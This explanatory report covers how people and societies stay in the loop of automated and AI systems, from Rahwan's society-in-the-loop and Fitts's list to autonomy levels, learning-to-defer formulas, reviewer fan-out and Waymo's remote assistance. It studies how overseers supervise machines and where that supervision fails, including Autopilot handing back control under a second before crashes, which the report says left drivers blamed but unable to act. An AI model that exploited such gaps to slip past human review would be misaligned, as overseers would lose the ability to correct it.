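# Keeping people and society in the loop of AI and robotic systems

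## What it means to have a person, or a society, in the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person keeps a role in the decisions of an automated system, such as an autopilot, a credit-scoring program, a software agent or a weapon. "Society in the loop" extends the idea from one person to everyone the system affects. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the term for systems that affect so many people, with such different interests, that no single supervisor can represent them all.

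The loop in both phrases is a control loop, the cycle in which a machine measures something, acts on it and measures the result. For example, a bank's loan program reads data about an applicant, such as age, income and past debts (sensing). It computes a score for how likely the applicant is to repay (interpreting), compares the score with the bank's cut-off (deciding) and issues a loan or a refusal (acting). Months later, the bank uses repayment records to adjust the program (feedback). An armed drone can go through the same cycle with a camera, software that labels the figures in the picture, a choice of target, a missile, and another look through the camera.

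The bank's feedback is incomplete. Its records show when a borrower defaults, but not when the program wrongly refuses an applicant, because that applicant has no loan to repay. Some errors come to light only if somebody looks at the individual case.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person can stand in different places in this cycle. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three arrangements, and their definitions fit machines of any kind:

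- Human in the loop: the machine does part of the task, then stops until a person acts. The bank's program computes a score, but no letter goes out before a loan officer signs it.
- Human on the loop: the machine does the whole task by itself while a person watches and can step in. The program issues its own decisions, and the officer follows them on a screen and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the machine does the whole task and nobody can intervene. The program issues loans and refusals, and no one at the bank can hold one back.

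Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the same three classes to robotic weapons, and DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) still quotes its wording. The American drones of 2012 were in the first class, since a person made the final decision to fire. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire without a person's approval, under human supervision, because an incoming attack may leave no time for a person to respond. Waiting for approval slows a machine down, but a machine that doesn't wait may do harm before its supervisor understands what is happening.

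The supervision may also be very thin. According to the military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, the operator of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to override it, and few operators want to contradict the machine. Where supervision is too limited to matter, Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as if nobody were on the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, instead counts anyone involved in a particular decision, however useless their involvement, because the three want to study the people whom laws actually put there. An operator with a veto and no time to use it is in the loop for Crootof and her colleagues, on the loop for Scharre and Horowitz, and in effect out of it for Human Rights Watch. The US Defense Department's directive on such weapons adds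 to the confusion by using "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons that a person supervises and for weapons that no one does, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

The three labels mean little until one names the task. An "autonomous" car drives by itself, but a passenger still picks the destination. Scharre and Horowitz remark that a land mine and a toaster both leave the human out of the loop once someone has set them, so the label is a poor guide to danger. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. If its task is to move the cabin up and down, the human left the loop when buildings stopped employing elevator operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. A company or ministry that promises a human in the loop therefore promises something definite only if it specifies which decision it means. Finer scales, called levels of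 automation, divide the task further.

An older engineering idea, supervisory control, underlies the arrangements that keep a person in the loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes the 1992 definition by Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT: one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", and this computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" through effectors, which are the motors, valves or other devices it uses to act on the world. The computer runs the process between the supervisor's instructions.

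Supervisory control commonly takes one of two forms. In the first, the process runs continuously while the supervisor checks on it and changes the program when necessary, which puts the person on the loop. In the second, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next one, which puts the person in the loop. Both forms let engineers automate the parts of a job they have mastered and leave the rest to the supervisor. Both also work over a slow radio link, because the machine makes urgent corrections itself. Rahwan uses "human in the loop" for supervisory control in general, so his examples include a pilot monitoring an autopilot, who is on the loop in the stricter terms above.

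In machine learning, "human in the loop" can also refer to people who supply the data a model learns from, such as workers who label photographs or email users who help train a spam filter by marking messages as spam. These people shape the model's later behaviour, but they do not supervise its decisions before it carries them out. In this report, the phrase always has the supervisory sense.

### What the person is there for

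Rahwan gives the person in the loop two functions. One is to notice when the system goes wrong and correct it. For example, if a typing error in a bank's data turns an adult applicant into a child and the program refuses the loan, an officer who sees the applicant's photograph can spot the error. Similarly, if an armed drone's vision software mistakes a civilian for a combatant, "it is hoped" that the operator will override it.

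The other function of a human in the loop is to answer for harm. Rahwan argues that if somebody will bear the consequences of a mistake, that person has a reason to prevent it and the public has a reason to trust the system. The answerable person may be close to the decision, like a drone's operator, or far from it, like the programmers who spend years on a self-driving car. Rahwan finds it hard to think of an alternative to human accountability until someone discovers a way to punish algorithms. DiNapoli cites the same rationale, that a human in the loop helps ensure an actual person is accountable.

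The two functions coincide when the person who is accountable for an outcome is also the last one who could have changed it. Crootof and colleagues observe that supervisors are often in that position. Rahwan's point about incentives depends on this overlap, since fear of blame can lead people to prevent a mistake only if they are able to.

Correcting a system and answering for what it does are separate functions, and a person in the loop may have only one of them. American road-safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance program, gave up control less than one second before the first impact. At the moment of the crash a human driver was formally in charge and could take the blame, but could hardly have done anything about it. Crootof and her colleagues suggest that Tesla may have intended this, and they cite a press report that Elon Musk, its chief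 executive, often denied that the company was at fault by saying that Autopilot was off when the cars collided. The timings alone do not establish a motive. By contrast, a user who takes a message out of the spam folder corrects the filter but does not have to answer for what it does next.

Even a reviewer with time and authority may correct only some of a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud and send them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not check. If they didn't reply, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these automated fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were wrong, according to Crootof and her colleagues. The reviewers may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap between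 the two rates does not show how much they helped. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, but an error rate of 44 per cent would still leave many people wrongly accused.

Crootof and her colleagues list nine roles for the person in the loop. Besides correcting errors and carrying liability, the person may give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or slow the process down. Some of these roles conflict with accuracy, so a regulator who wants a human involved for the sake of dignity may knowingly accept more mistakes.

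### From one supervisor to a society

Ito (2016), then director of the MIT Media Lab, reported such a dispute at a meeting with philosophers, clergy and technologists. Some participants proposed that machines take over bail and parole decisions, where they might well be more accurate than judges. A philosopher and several of the clergy replied that it mattered more to society that judges be human than that they get the answer right.

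Ito saw two ways to answer the objection. The first was to give a human judge a machine as an assistant. Experience in medicine and aviation suggests that people sometimes overrule machines wrongly, and they may also grow complacent and leave decisions to the machine. The second was to have the public train the machine, so that people felt it fairly represented their values. Ito called this society in the loop, a phrase he credited to Rahwan, and described it as human-in-the-loop machine learning on a larger scale.

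Rahwan's own version starts from supervisory control and political philosophy. He published it in August 2016 as an essay, which the P2P Foundation's blog reposted as *Algorithmic Social Contract = Social contract between humans and governance algorithms*, and expanded it into the 2017 paper. He first asks what the equivalent of a drone's operator would be for software that steers millions of cars, filters the news for millions of citizens, or allocates labour and resources across an economy.

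To answer it, Rahwan looks at what a supervisor is supposed to achieve. A pilot who watches an autopilot needs skill and attention, but everyone concerned shares the goal of landing safely. Food inspection is another of his examples. With the cars, people's interests conflict. A manufacturer can program them to put first the safety of passengers, who own the cars or pay to ride in them. Pedestrians may then face a greater risk, although they had no part in the decision. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. A more skilful supervisor would not remove the conflict, because expertise cannot settle how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable for a given gain to a passenger.

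Societies already make trade-offs of this sort. A speed limit of zero would end traffic accidents but make driving pointless, so regulators look for a balance that people will accept and revise it as they learn. Rahwan expects this to be harder with software. A speed limit is a single public number, whereas a car's program contains many small design choices that may together shift risk from one group to another. A program that learns from experience can shift that risk further than its programmers intended.

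In political philosophy, balancing competing interests is the traditional problem of the social contract, the idea that a government's power is legitimate because the governed consent to it in return for order and the protection of their rights. Rahwan concludes that the public should relate to such software as citizens relate to a government. He summarizes the proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL is society in the loop and HITL is human in the loop. The proposal keeps human oversight and adds an agreement among those affected and a way to monitor whether the system complies.

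Society must agree on how to trade off values that a system could pursue, such as security and privacy, or different definitions of fairness. It must also agree on who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens, for example how passengers and pedestrians share the safety gains of driverless cars, or how much harm to civilians, if any, is acceptable in autonomous warfare.

That last example shows that a single machine can need both kinds of oversight. Rahwan leaves the drone's operator to judge whether the figure on the screen is a civilian, which is a question of fact. Society should decide how many civilian deaths a strike may risk, because an operator who has to decide that alone is making policy. The bank's program needs both kinds too. The loan officer can correct a wrong age, but the cut-off score determines how many sound applicants the bank turns away to avoid a bad loan, and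 someone chose that score long before the officer saw a file. Crootof and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's behaviour also depends on the engineers who set the risk tolerances, the insurers, the employers who require drivers to use the software and the officials who lay out the streets. People are already present throughout such a system, but Rahwan also demands that those who bear the consequences have a say in the terms on which it operates.

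With society included, the arrangement is still a loop. The public expresses its expectations, which surveys can help collect, and engineers translate them into goals and limits that a machine can follow. Auditors or others measure what the machine does, and the public judges the result and changes the terms. This loop is far slower than the operator's. Rahwan compares it to public feedback on laws and regulations rather than on frequent small decisions, though he expects the time between diagnosing a problem and adjusting for it to shrink. Because an applicant with the wrong age in her file cannot wait for a new law, the social contract in his formula adds to the human supervisor and cannot replace one.

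Rahwan takes up an objection from the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who warned in the 1920s against relying on public opinion in matters that require expertise. No layperson can be informed about every question of policy, and even an expert in medicine is a layperson in monetary policy. Lippmann therefore wanted the public only to check the use of power, with the help of experts who disagree openly. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that the public also shapes the moral norms by which people judge experts or algorithms. His reply holds for values but is weaker for trade-offs, because nobody can sensibly weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's without knowing how large each risk is, and the public depends on experts to estimate them.

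Accountability for harm is harder to extend from one person to a whole society than error correction is. Ito asked whether a public with enough influence over how self-driving cars behave might come to feel responsible for the damage they do, which would relieve manufacturers of part of their liability. Rahwan's account of the human supervisor gives a reason for doubt. Accountability was supposed to work because a particular person had something to lose from a mistake, but a citizen who shares responsibility for a crash with millions of others would lose almost nothing.

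## How work is divided between people and machines

Keeping a person in a system means deciding which parts of the job that person will do. Engineers call this decision function allocation, and most accounts of it begin with air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on how people and machines might share the work of a future air navigation system. The report lists eleven abilities, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list.

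Fitts and his colleagues thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part at the right time, drawing general conclusions from particular cases (induction), and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and reasoning from rules (deduction), and doing many different things at once. A designer who follows the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people.

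The report was more cautious. It said that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. It also expressed doubt that people could watch a complex machine and take over when it broke down, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later included among the "ironies of automation".

Machines have since overtaken people on parts of the list. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite software that recognized faces, read lips or answered quiz questions better than people under certain conditions, and machine learning is itself a form of induction. They still defend the list as a theory of what engineers actually automate. Engineers do tend to automate routine work first and leave planning and diagnosis to people. But even if the list describes common practice well, it may be poor advice, because that practice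 could leave people with a job that nobody does well.

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted in 1963 that the facts on such lists were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that an engineer making this comparison has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms, such as speed, accuracy and capacity. Once the description is exact enough, someone can build a machine that meets it, and the designer no longer needs the person. Jordan regarded people and machines as complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. He therefore thought designers should look at how each can make up for what the other lacks.

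Fitts held a similar view by 1962. He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performed a function, engineers could in principle build a device to do it as well or better, so a failure to build one only showed ignorance of psychology. He called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou reply to Jordan that the list reserved for people exactly the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. On this reading the list avoids the paradox, but people's share of the work shrinks whenever engineers learn to describe another ability mechanically.

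The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already proposed a closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He suggested that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very improbable situations, while computers do the routine work in between. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that his sample was poor because he had observed only himself.

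This division looks much like Fitts's, but Licklider expected people and computers to work together so closely that it would often be hard to separate their contributions. Because many problems cannot be fully stated in advance, a person would try an idea, the computer would expose a flaw in it, and the person would change the question. He contrasted this with systems in which people do only what engineers have failed to automate.

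Licklider conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of its functions, and he thought the partnership between people and machines could last anywhere from 10 to 500 years before then. His argument for keeping people involved depends on their being useful. The clergy in Ito's account wanted human judges even if machines were more accurate, so their reason would still apply if machines improved.

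### Wiener and Samuel on control

Licklider assumed that people would set the goals, at least in the early years. Two months later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) doubted that setting the goals would keep people in control. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. It rates each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. A learning version also reviews earlier games and adjusts the weights to fit those that ended in wins. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, this version could beat its programmer. The programmer, who had chosen the factors, could no longer foresee its strategy.

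Wiener's main concern was that people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished. A supervisor needs both the power to stop the machine and enough information to know when to stop it. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, who cannot stand up even though his muscles work, because he does not feel the position of his limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, "we had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

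Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except in the occasional malfunction. He says its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules.

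Samuel's reply answers Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines with clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, but it does little to answer his bottle factory example. The machine in that example has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner asked, and the owner is ruined because he realizes too late what he asked for. A subsidiary intention can be just as surprising, even if every step leading to it follows the rules.

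Wiener and Samuel largely held to their positions. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but he attributed it to people's intellectual laziness. Samuel (1981), in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, still called his later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. In the same comments, he said computers were a million times faster than the brain. By Wiener's reasoning, that speed makes supervision harder, whoever is to blame. Dividing work sensibly therefore requires considering whether a person can act in time, as well as who is better at the task.

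### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts and his co-authors had sketched four possible arrangements for air traffic control, from fully automatic operation to control by people with better displays. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote operation of undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten. Later writers usually follow the simpler version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

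1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
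9. It acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should.
10. It decides and acts on everything without regard to the person.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the bank's program recommends refusing a loan while the loan officer is at lunch, the refusal letter waits for her approval at level 5, which puts her "in the loop". At level 6 she is "on the loop", and the letter goes out unless she vetoes it in time. The choice between the levels should depend on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more harm. A gas company may prefer a valve that closes unless someone objects, because a leak could cause an explosion, but few people would want their bank to send large payments on the same terms.

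The scale does not distinguish between long and short veto periods, so it does not reflect Wiener's worry about speed. An officer who has a day to object and a C-RAM operator who has half a second are both at level 6, although only the officer has time to look into the case.

The ten levels also barely describe how the machine gathers and interprets information before anyone chooses an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

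Imagine an undersea robot that inspects a gas pipeline:

- Acquiring information: the robot steers its own cameras and sonar along the pipe and discards blurred pictures. This stage is highly automated.
- Analysing it: software marks possible cracks, but an engineer on the ship measures the doubtful ones herself, so the automation is moderate.
- Choosing an action: the software recommends closing a valve and waits for the engineer's approval, which is level 5 on the scale.
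- Acting: once she approves, the robot's arm grips and turns the valve without further instructions. Automation is high again.

The manufacturer could call this robot autonomous, and the pipeline company could say it has a human in the loop. Both would be right about some stage. But the stages depend on each other. The engineer can reject a recommendation, but she sees only the pictures the robot kept. If the robot discarded the only clear view of a crack at the first stage, her approval at the third stage cannot make up for the missing picture.

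Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to use the model to compare alternatives. A designer picks a degree of automation for each stage, considers its effect on the person's workload, skills and awareness of the situation, and then weighs the machine's reliability and the cost of its errors. For the pipeline, the engineer might get better results from a robot that keeps every picture, or she might have more pictures than she can review.

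### Cars and software agents

The best-known scale today is for cars, from the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines six levels according to who drives and who must step in when the automation cannot continue. At level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2, it handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver can stop watching in certain conditions but must take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within the area and conditions it was designed for, and a level 5 car has no such limits.

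The step from SAE level 2 to level 3 matters most for the person, because the duty to watch the road passes to the car. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, cites the SAE levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. The levels suit that purpose because they give each party a duty, so a rule that permits "level 3" makes clear what the driver may stop doing.

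AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions with software tools, have no standard scale of autonomy yet. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose grading them by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and treat it as separate from the agent's capability. As an illustration, they sketch how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, might respond at five levels of autonomy to the same request for research on the economic impact of generative AI.

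| User's role | Who plans the research | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user, with help from the agent on request | Direct all the work and approve anything the agent suggests |
| 2. Collaborator | Both, dividing the tasks between them | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
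| 4. Approver | The agent, which only displays its plan | Supply passwords and approve or reject certain actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent, which revises the plan by itself | Read the activity logs and switch the agent off |

At higher levels, the agent takes over both small and large decisions from the user. When the collaborating agent cannot read an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to obtain it. At the approver level, the agent requests a password and skips the article if it doesn't get one. The consulting agent may ask what sort of report the user would like, whereas at the approver level the agent proposes a short document in bullet points, which the user can accept or reject. Licklider reserved forming hypotheses for people, and in this example the user, as collaborator, still forms them. From the approver level upwards, the agent produces and refines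 the research questions by itself.

The observer is hard to place in the older vocabulary. He or she is on the loop, because an emergency switch lets the observer stop the agent entirely, but cannot correct a single decision and let the work continue. Feng and colleagues see few good uses for this level. They mention closed test environments and tasks so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

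They also count other AI systems as users. A chatbot that asks a medical agent for information becomes that agent's user, and could be its approver. An agent certified at level 4 may therefore have no human approver, so a company that relies on the label would need to check whether a person or another AI system gives the approval.

Other scales use the same words and numbers differently. "Level 2" by itself could mean a list of options, a car that steers while its driver watches, or an agent that shares the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the roles of Feng and colleagues with those that Morris and colleagues gave to the AI in 2023. An "AI as a consultant" contributes only when a person calls on it, but a "user as a consultant" advises an agent leading the work. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has four levels.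 The lowest includes software that proposes something and waits for confirmation, which is halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, and the highest is "human-out-of-the-loop". *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by matching each of its five levels to a range on the 1978 scale.

### Whether levels mislead

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automating part of a job transforms what people do in the rest of it, contrary to what all these scales suggest. People have to adapt their skills and routines, so in their view no list of "who does what" can capture the effects of automation. They propose asking instead how people and machines can get along together.

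Driving partly supports their argument. A driver who moves from level 1 to level 2 hands over more of the steering and speed control, but gains the job of supervising a machine that does both. Something similar happens to the user of Feng and colleagues' research agent. As a collaborator, she leaves the reading to the agent but analyses the datasets herself, so she knows why a particular one matters. As an approver, she gets a request for access to an analysis tool, to be used on data the agent chose and she may never have looked at. She has fewer tasks, but to answer sensibly she has to reconstruct what the agent was doing. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve requests carelessly.

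The computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object that autonomy is not a single quantity, and in 2013 they listed belief in levels of autonomy among the "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems. A machine may be able to manage without help, or it may be free to act without permission, and these can vary separately. The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for agents does not distinguish the two, although their framework starts by separating them. An evaluator first lets the agent work alone, then adds approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it reaches a set success rate, and grades it by the help it needed. A low grade could mean that the developers built a capable agent to ask first or that the agent could not do the task, a difference that matters to a supervisor.

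Coactive design, developed by Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and others, starts from how people and machines depend on each other. For each part of a task, the designer works out who can do it, who could help, and what that help would require. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it. In the pipeline example, the robot's arm turns the valve by itself, but the engineer could help with a stuck valve if her screen showed the force on the gripper and she had a control to adjust it. These additions would let her help when the automation had difficulty, without changing the robot's ordinary operation or, therefore, its level.

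Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) had changed Fitts's list in a related way in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*. Their "un-Fitts list" describes how machines can extend people's abilities and how people keep machines adjusted to the circumstances.

Defenders of allocation reply that a designer still has to decide whether to automate the valve. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer to such questions and are hard to test. They cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that people who give up on allocation can't expect engineers to listen. The complaint is fair when applied to general calls for teamwork, but less so for coactive design, which produces specific requirements for screens and controls, though producing them takes a designer far more work than picking a number. Neither camp had settled the matter by the time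 *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reported little progress in balancing the roles of people and computers after more than sixty years.

A rough scale is useful when many people have to compare systems quickly. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate. Buyers could use the certificates to rule out agents that never consult anyone, without studying how each one works.

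An agent with a lower level of autonomy is not always less risky. Feng and colleagues imagine two agents in a safety test of the ability to earn money autonomously. The level 5 agent succeeds by itself, while the level 4 agent fails because it stops for approval, and so appears safer. If the level 4 agent needs only one click from a user to continue, the two are about equally risky.

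## Which decisions go to a person, and how many machines one person can supervise

A user can approve an agent's next step with one click, but she may need several minutes to find out whether she should. If requests arrive faster than she can check them, she has to let some wait or approve them without checking. Designers therefore have to decide which decisions need a person's attention and how many machines one person can supervise.

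### The deferral rule

When a machine hands a case to a person, researchers call it deferral. Comparing costs gives a simple rule for when to defer. Suppose the bank's loan program estimates the probability *p* that its decision on an application is wrong. A mistake costs the bank an amount *C*, whoever makes it. The loan officer gets a share *q* of such cases wrong, and her review costs *r*.

If the program decides, the bank can expect to lose *pC*. If the officer decides, the bank pays *r* and can expect to lose *qC*. Deferral is cheaper when *pC* > *qC* + *r*, and dividing by *C* gives the rule:

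*p* > *q* + *r*/*C*

Suppose the officer is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, her review costs $20 and a mistake costs $1,000. The program should then hand over any case in which its own chance of error exceeds 7 per cent, which is the officer's 5 per cent error rate plus the cost of her review as a share of the cost of a mistake (2 per cent). If a mistake costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 5.02 per cent.

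Higher stakes lower the threshold for review, but never below the officer's own error rate. If the program has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong and she has a 5 per cent chance, the bank should leave the case to the program even with a million dollars at stake. Reviewing a case is never worth her time if a mistake would cost less than about $21. The rule assumes that her judgement replaces the program's. If she checks its answer instead, the two together may do better than either alone, unless automation bias leads her to simply agree with it.

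Waiting for a person also has a cost, *d*, which raises the threshold to *q* + (*r* + *d*)/*C*. If some applicants go to another bank rather than wait a day, at an average cost to the bank of $30 per deferred case, the threshold in the first example rises from 7 to 10 per cent. When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, waiting would do as much harm as the mistake itself, so the threshold is above 100 per cent and the car has to act by itself.

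### Learning when to defer

The bank knows neither error rate in advance, and both vary from case to case. In the simplest approach, rejection learning, the program passes on any case where its confidence is low, regardless of who receives it. Suppose the program is wrong about 20 per cent of self-employed applicants and 15 per cent of recent immigrants. The officer is wrong about 30 per cent of the self-employed but only 4 per cent of the immigrants, because she can phone their former employers. With *r*/*C* at 2 per cent, the thresholds are 32 per cent for the self-employed and 6 per cent for the immigrants. The program should therefore keep the self-employed and defer the immigrants, but rejection learning would defer the self-employed first.

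In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which a model adapts to the strengths and weaknesses of the person who will receive its deferred cases. They compared it with rejection learning for three types of decision-maker. Learning to defer was more accurate at each rate of deferral, and the best such models outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier. They also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

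Mozannar and Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their system consists of a classifier, which predicts an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. The system learns both from samples of the expert's past decisions. Deferral is in effect an extra answer, so the loan program can choose "will repay", "will default" or "ask the officer". Training penalizes it for choosing to ask if the officer got the case wrong.

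*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes this penalty as *α* times the expert's error (1 if she is wrong, 0 if she is right) plus a fixed consulting cost *β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = *r*/*C*, the average penalty is *q* + *r*/*C*, which is the threshold derived above, except that *q* now depends on the features of the case. A count of mistakes is hard for a learning algorithm to minimize, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother function. They show that this function is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule.

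Training of this kind requires cases with both the expert's decision and the right answer, which the bank lacks for the applicants it refused.

### Confident mistakes and overloaded reviewers

The rule sends the officer only the cases that the program rates as doubtful, so it depends on the program's estimate of its own error. Suppose a typing error makes an adult applicant appear to be a child. The file is complete and gives a clear reason to refuse, so the program may put its chance of error at 1 per cent. The officer never gets the file and won't discover that the program makes such mistakes. The bank can guard against this by also sending her a random sample of the confident decisions. If the estimated error rate for these is 1 per cent, she should find about 2 mistakes in a sample of 200. If she finds 20, the bank should stop relying on the estimates.

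The simple rule treats *q* and *d* as fixed, but a tired officer makes more mistakes and an overloaded one takes longer to reach each case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy vary with the work she has already done. It also sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases she receives. Limits of 55 and 65 per cent, for example, leave the machine with about 40 per cent.

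*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) raises the penalty for deferring a case to an expert when the experts are busy. The loan program would then decide a doubtful application itself on a busy afternoon but hand the same application to the officer on a quiet morning. This makes good use of the officer's time, but two applicants with identical files may be treated differently because of when they applied. A bank that promises a human review of every doubtful application could not use this policy.

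Even a good deferral method cannot help if reviewers permanently receive more work than they can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where losses can be high, caps the time reviewers spend in each period, say to 100 hours a week. Cases above the cap wait in a queue, which grows without limit if the average load is higher than the cap. With 105 hours of new work a week, the backlog would reach 260 hours after a year, and a new case would wait more than two and a half weeks.

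The institution then has to hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. If the officer has time for only 50 applications a week, the bank should give her the 50 in which her judgement is likely to save the most. The cost of reviewing one of them is then the benefit the bank gives up by not reviewing the best case left out, rather than her wage.

### Fan-out

Attention also limits how many machines one person can supervise without performance falling, a number that robotics researchers call fan-out. A common estimate uses two durations. The neglect time is how long a machine works well without attention, and the interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again:

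fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If drones searching for a missing hiker can each work for nine minutes before needing one minute of help, an operator can help nine others in the meantime, so she can supervise ten. If each interaction takes two more minutes, because pictures arrive over a slow link or she has to work out what the drone was doing, it occupies her for three minutes and the fan-out drops from ten to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

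Even without those delays, ten is a best case, because it assumes that no two drones need help at once. In practice, some will. In a standard queueing model with random times and the same averages, each of ten drones would wait about two minutes per request, even though the operator would be idle about a sixth of the time. With four drones, the average wait would be about 20 seconds. A two-minute wait may not matter if the drone is hovering over an empty field, but it may if the hiker is about to move out of view.

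Careful judgement also lowers the fan-out. If the operator needs ten minutes to work out whether a figure in the picture is the hiker, the formula gives 1.9, so she could not quite keep up with two drones. A commander who wants one person to supervise a large swarm therefore has to make the drones' requests rare or the person's answers quick, and quick answers are likely to be less careful.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

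Robotaxi companies do not usually assign each person a fixed group of cars. At Waymo, a car's request for advice goes to any qualified agent who is free, and the agent then returns to a common pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet has since grown to more than 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. Waymo's total workforce of agents must be larger than 70, because that figure counts only those on duty at one time, although Jalopnik gives it as the number Waymo employs.

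Waymo has 43 cars for each agent on duty, but some of the cars are parked or charging, and the agents do not continuously monitor any of them. The weekly totals better show how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents were busy every minute, they could spend no more than about a minute and three-quarters on the average ride.

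Companies have not disclosed how much of that time the cars actually use. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate the neglect time or tell whether a company has enough people on duty.

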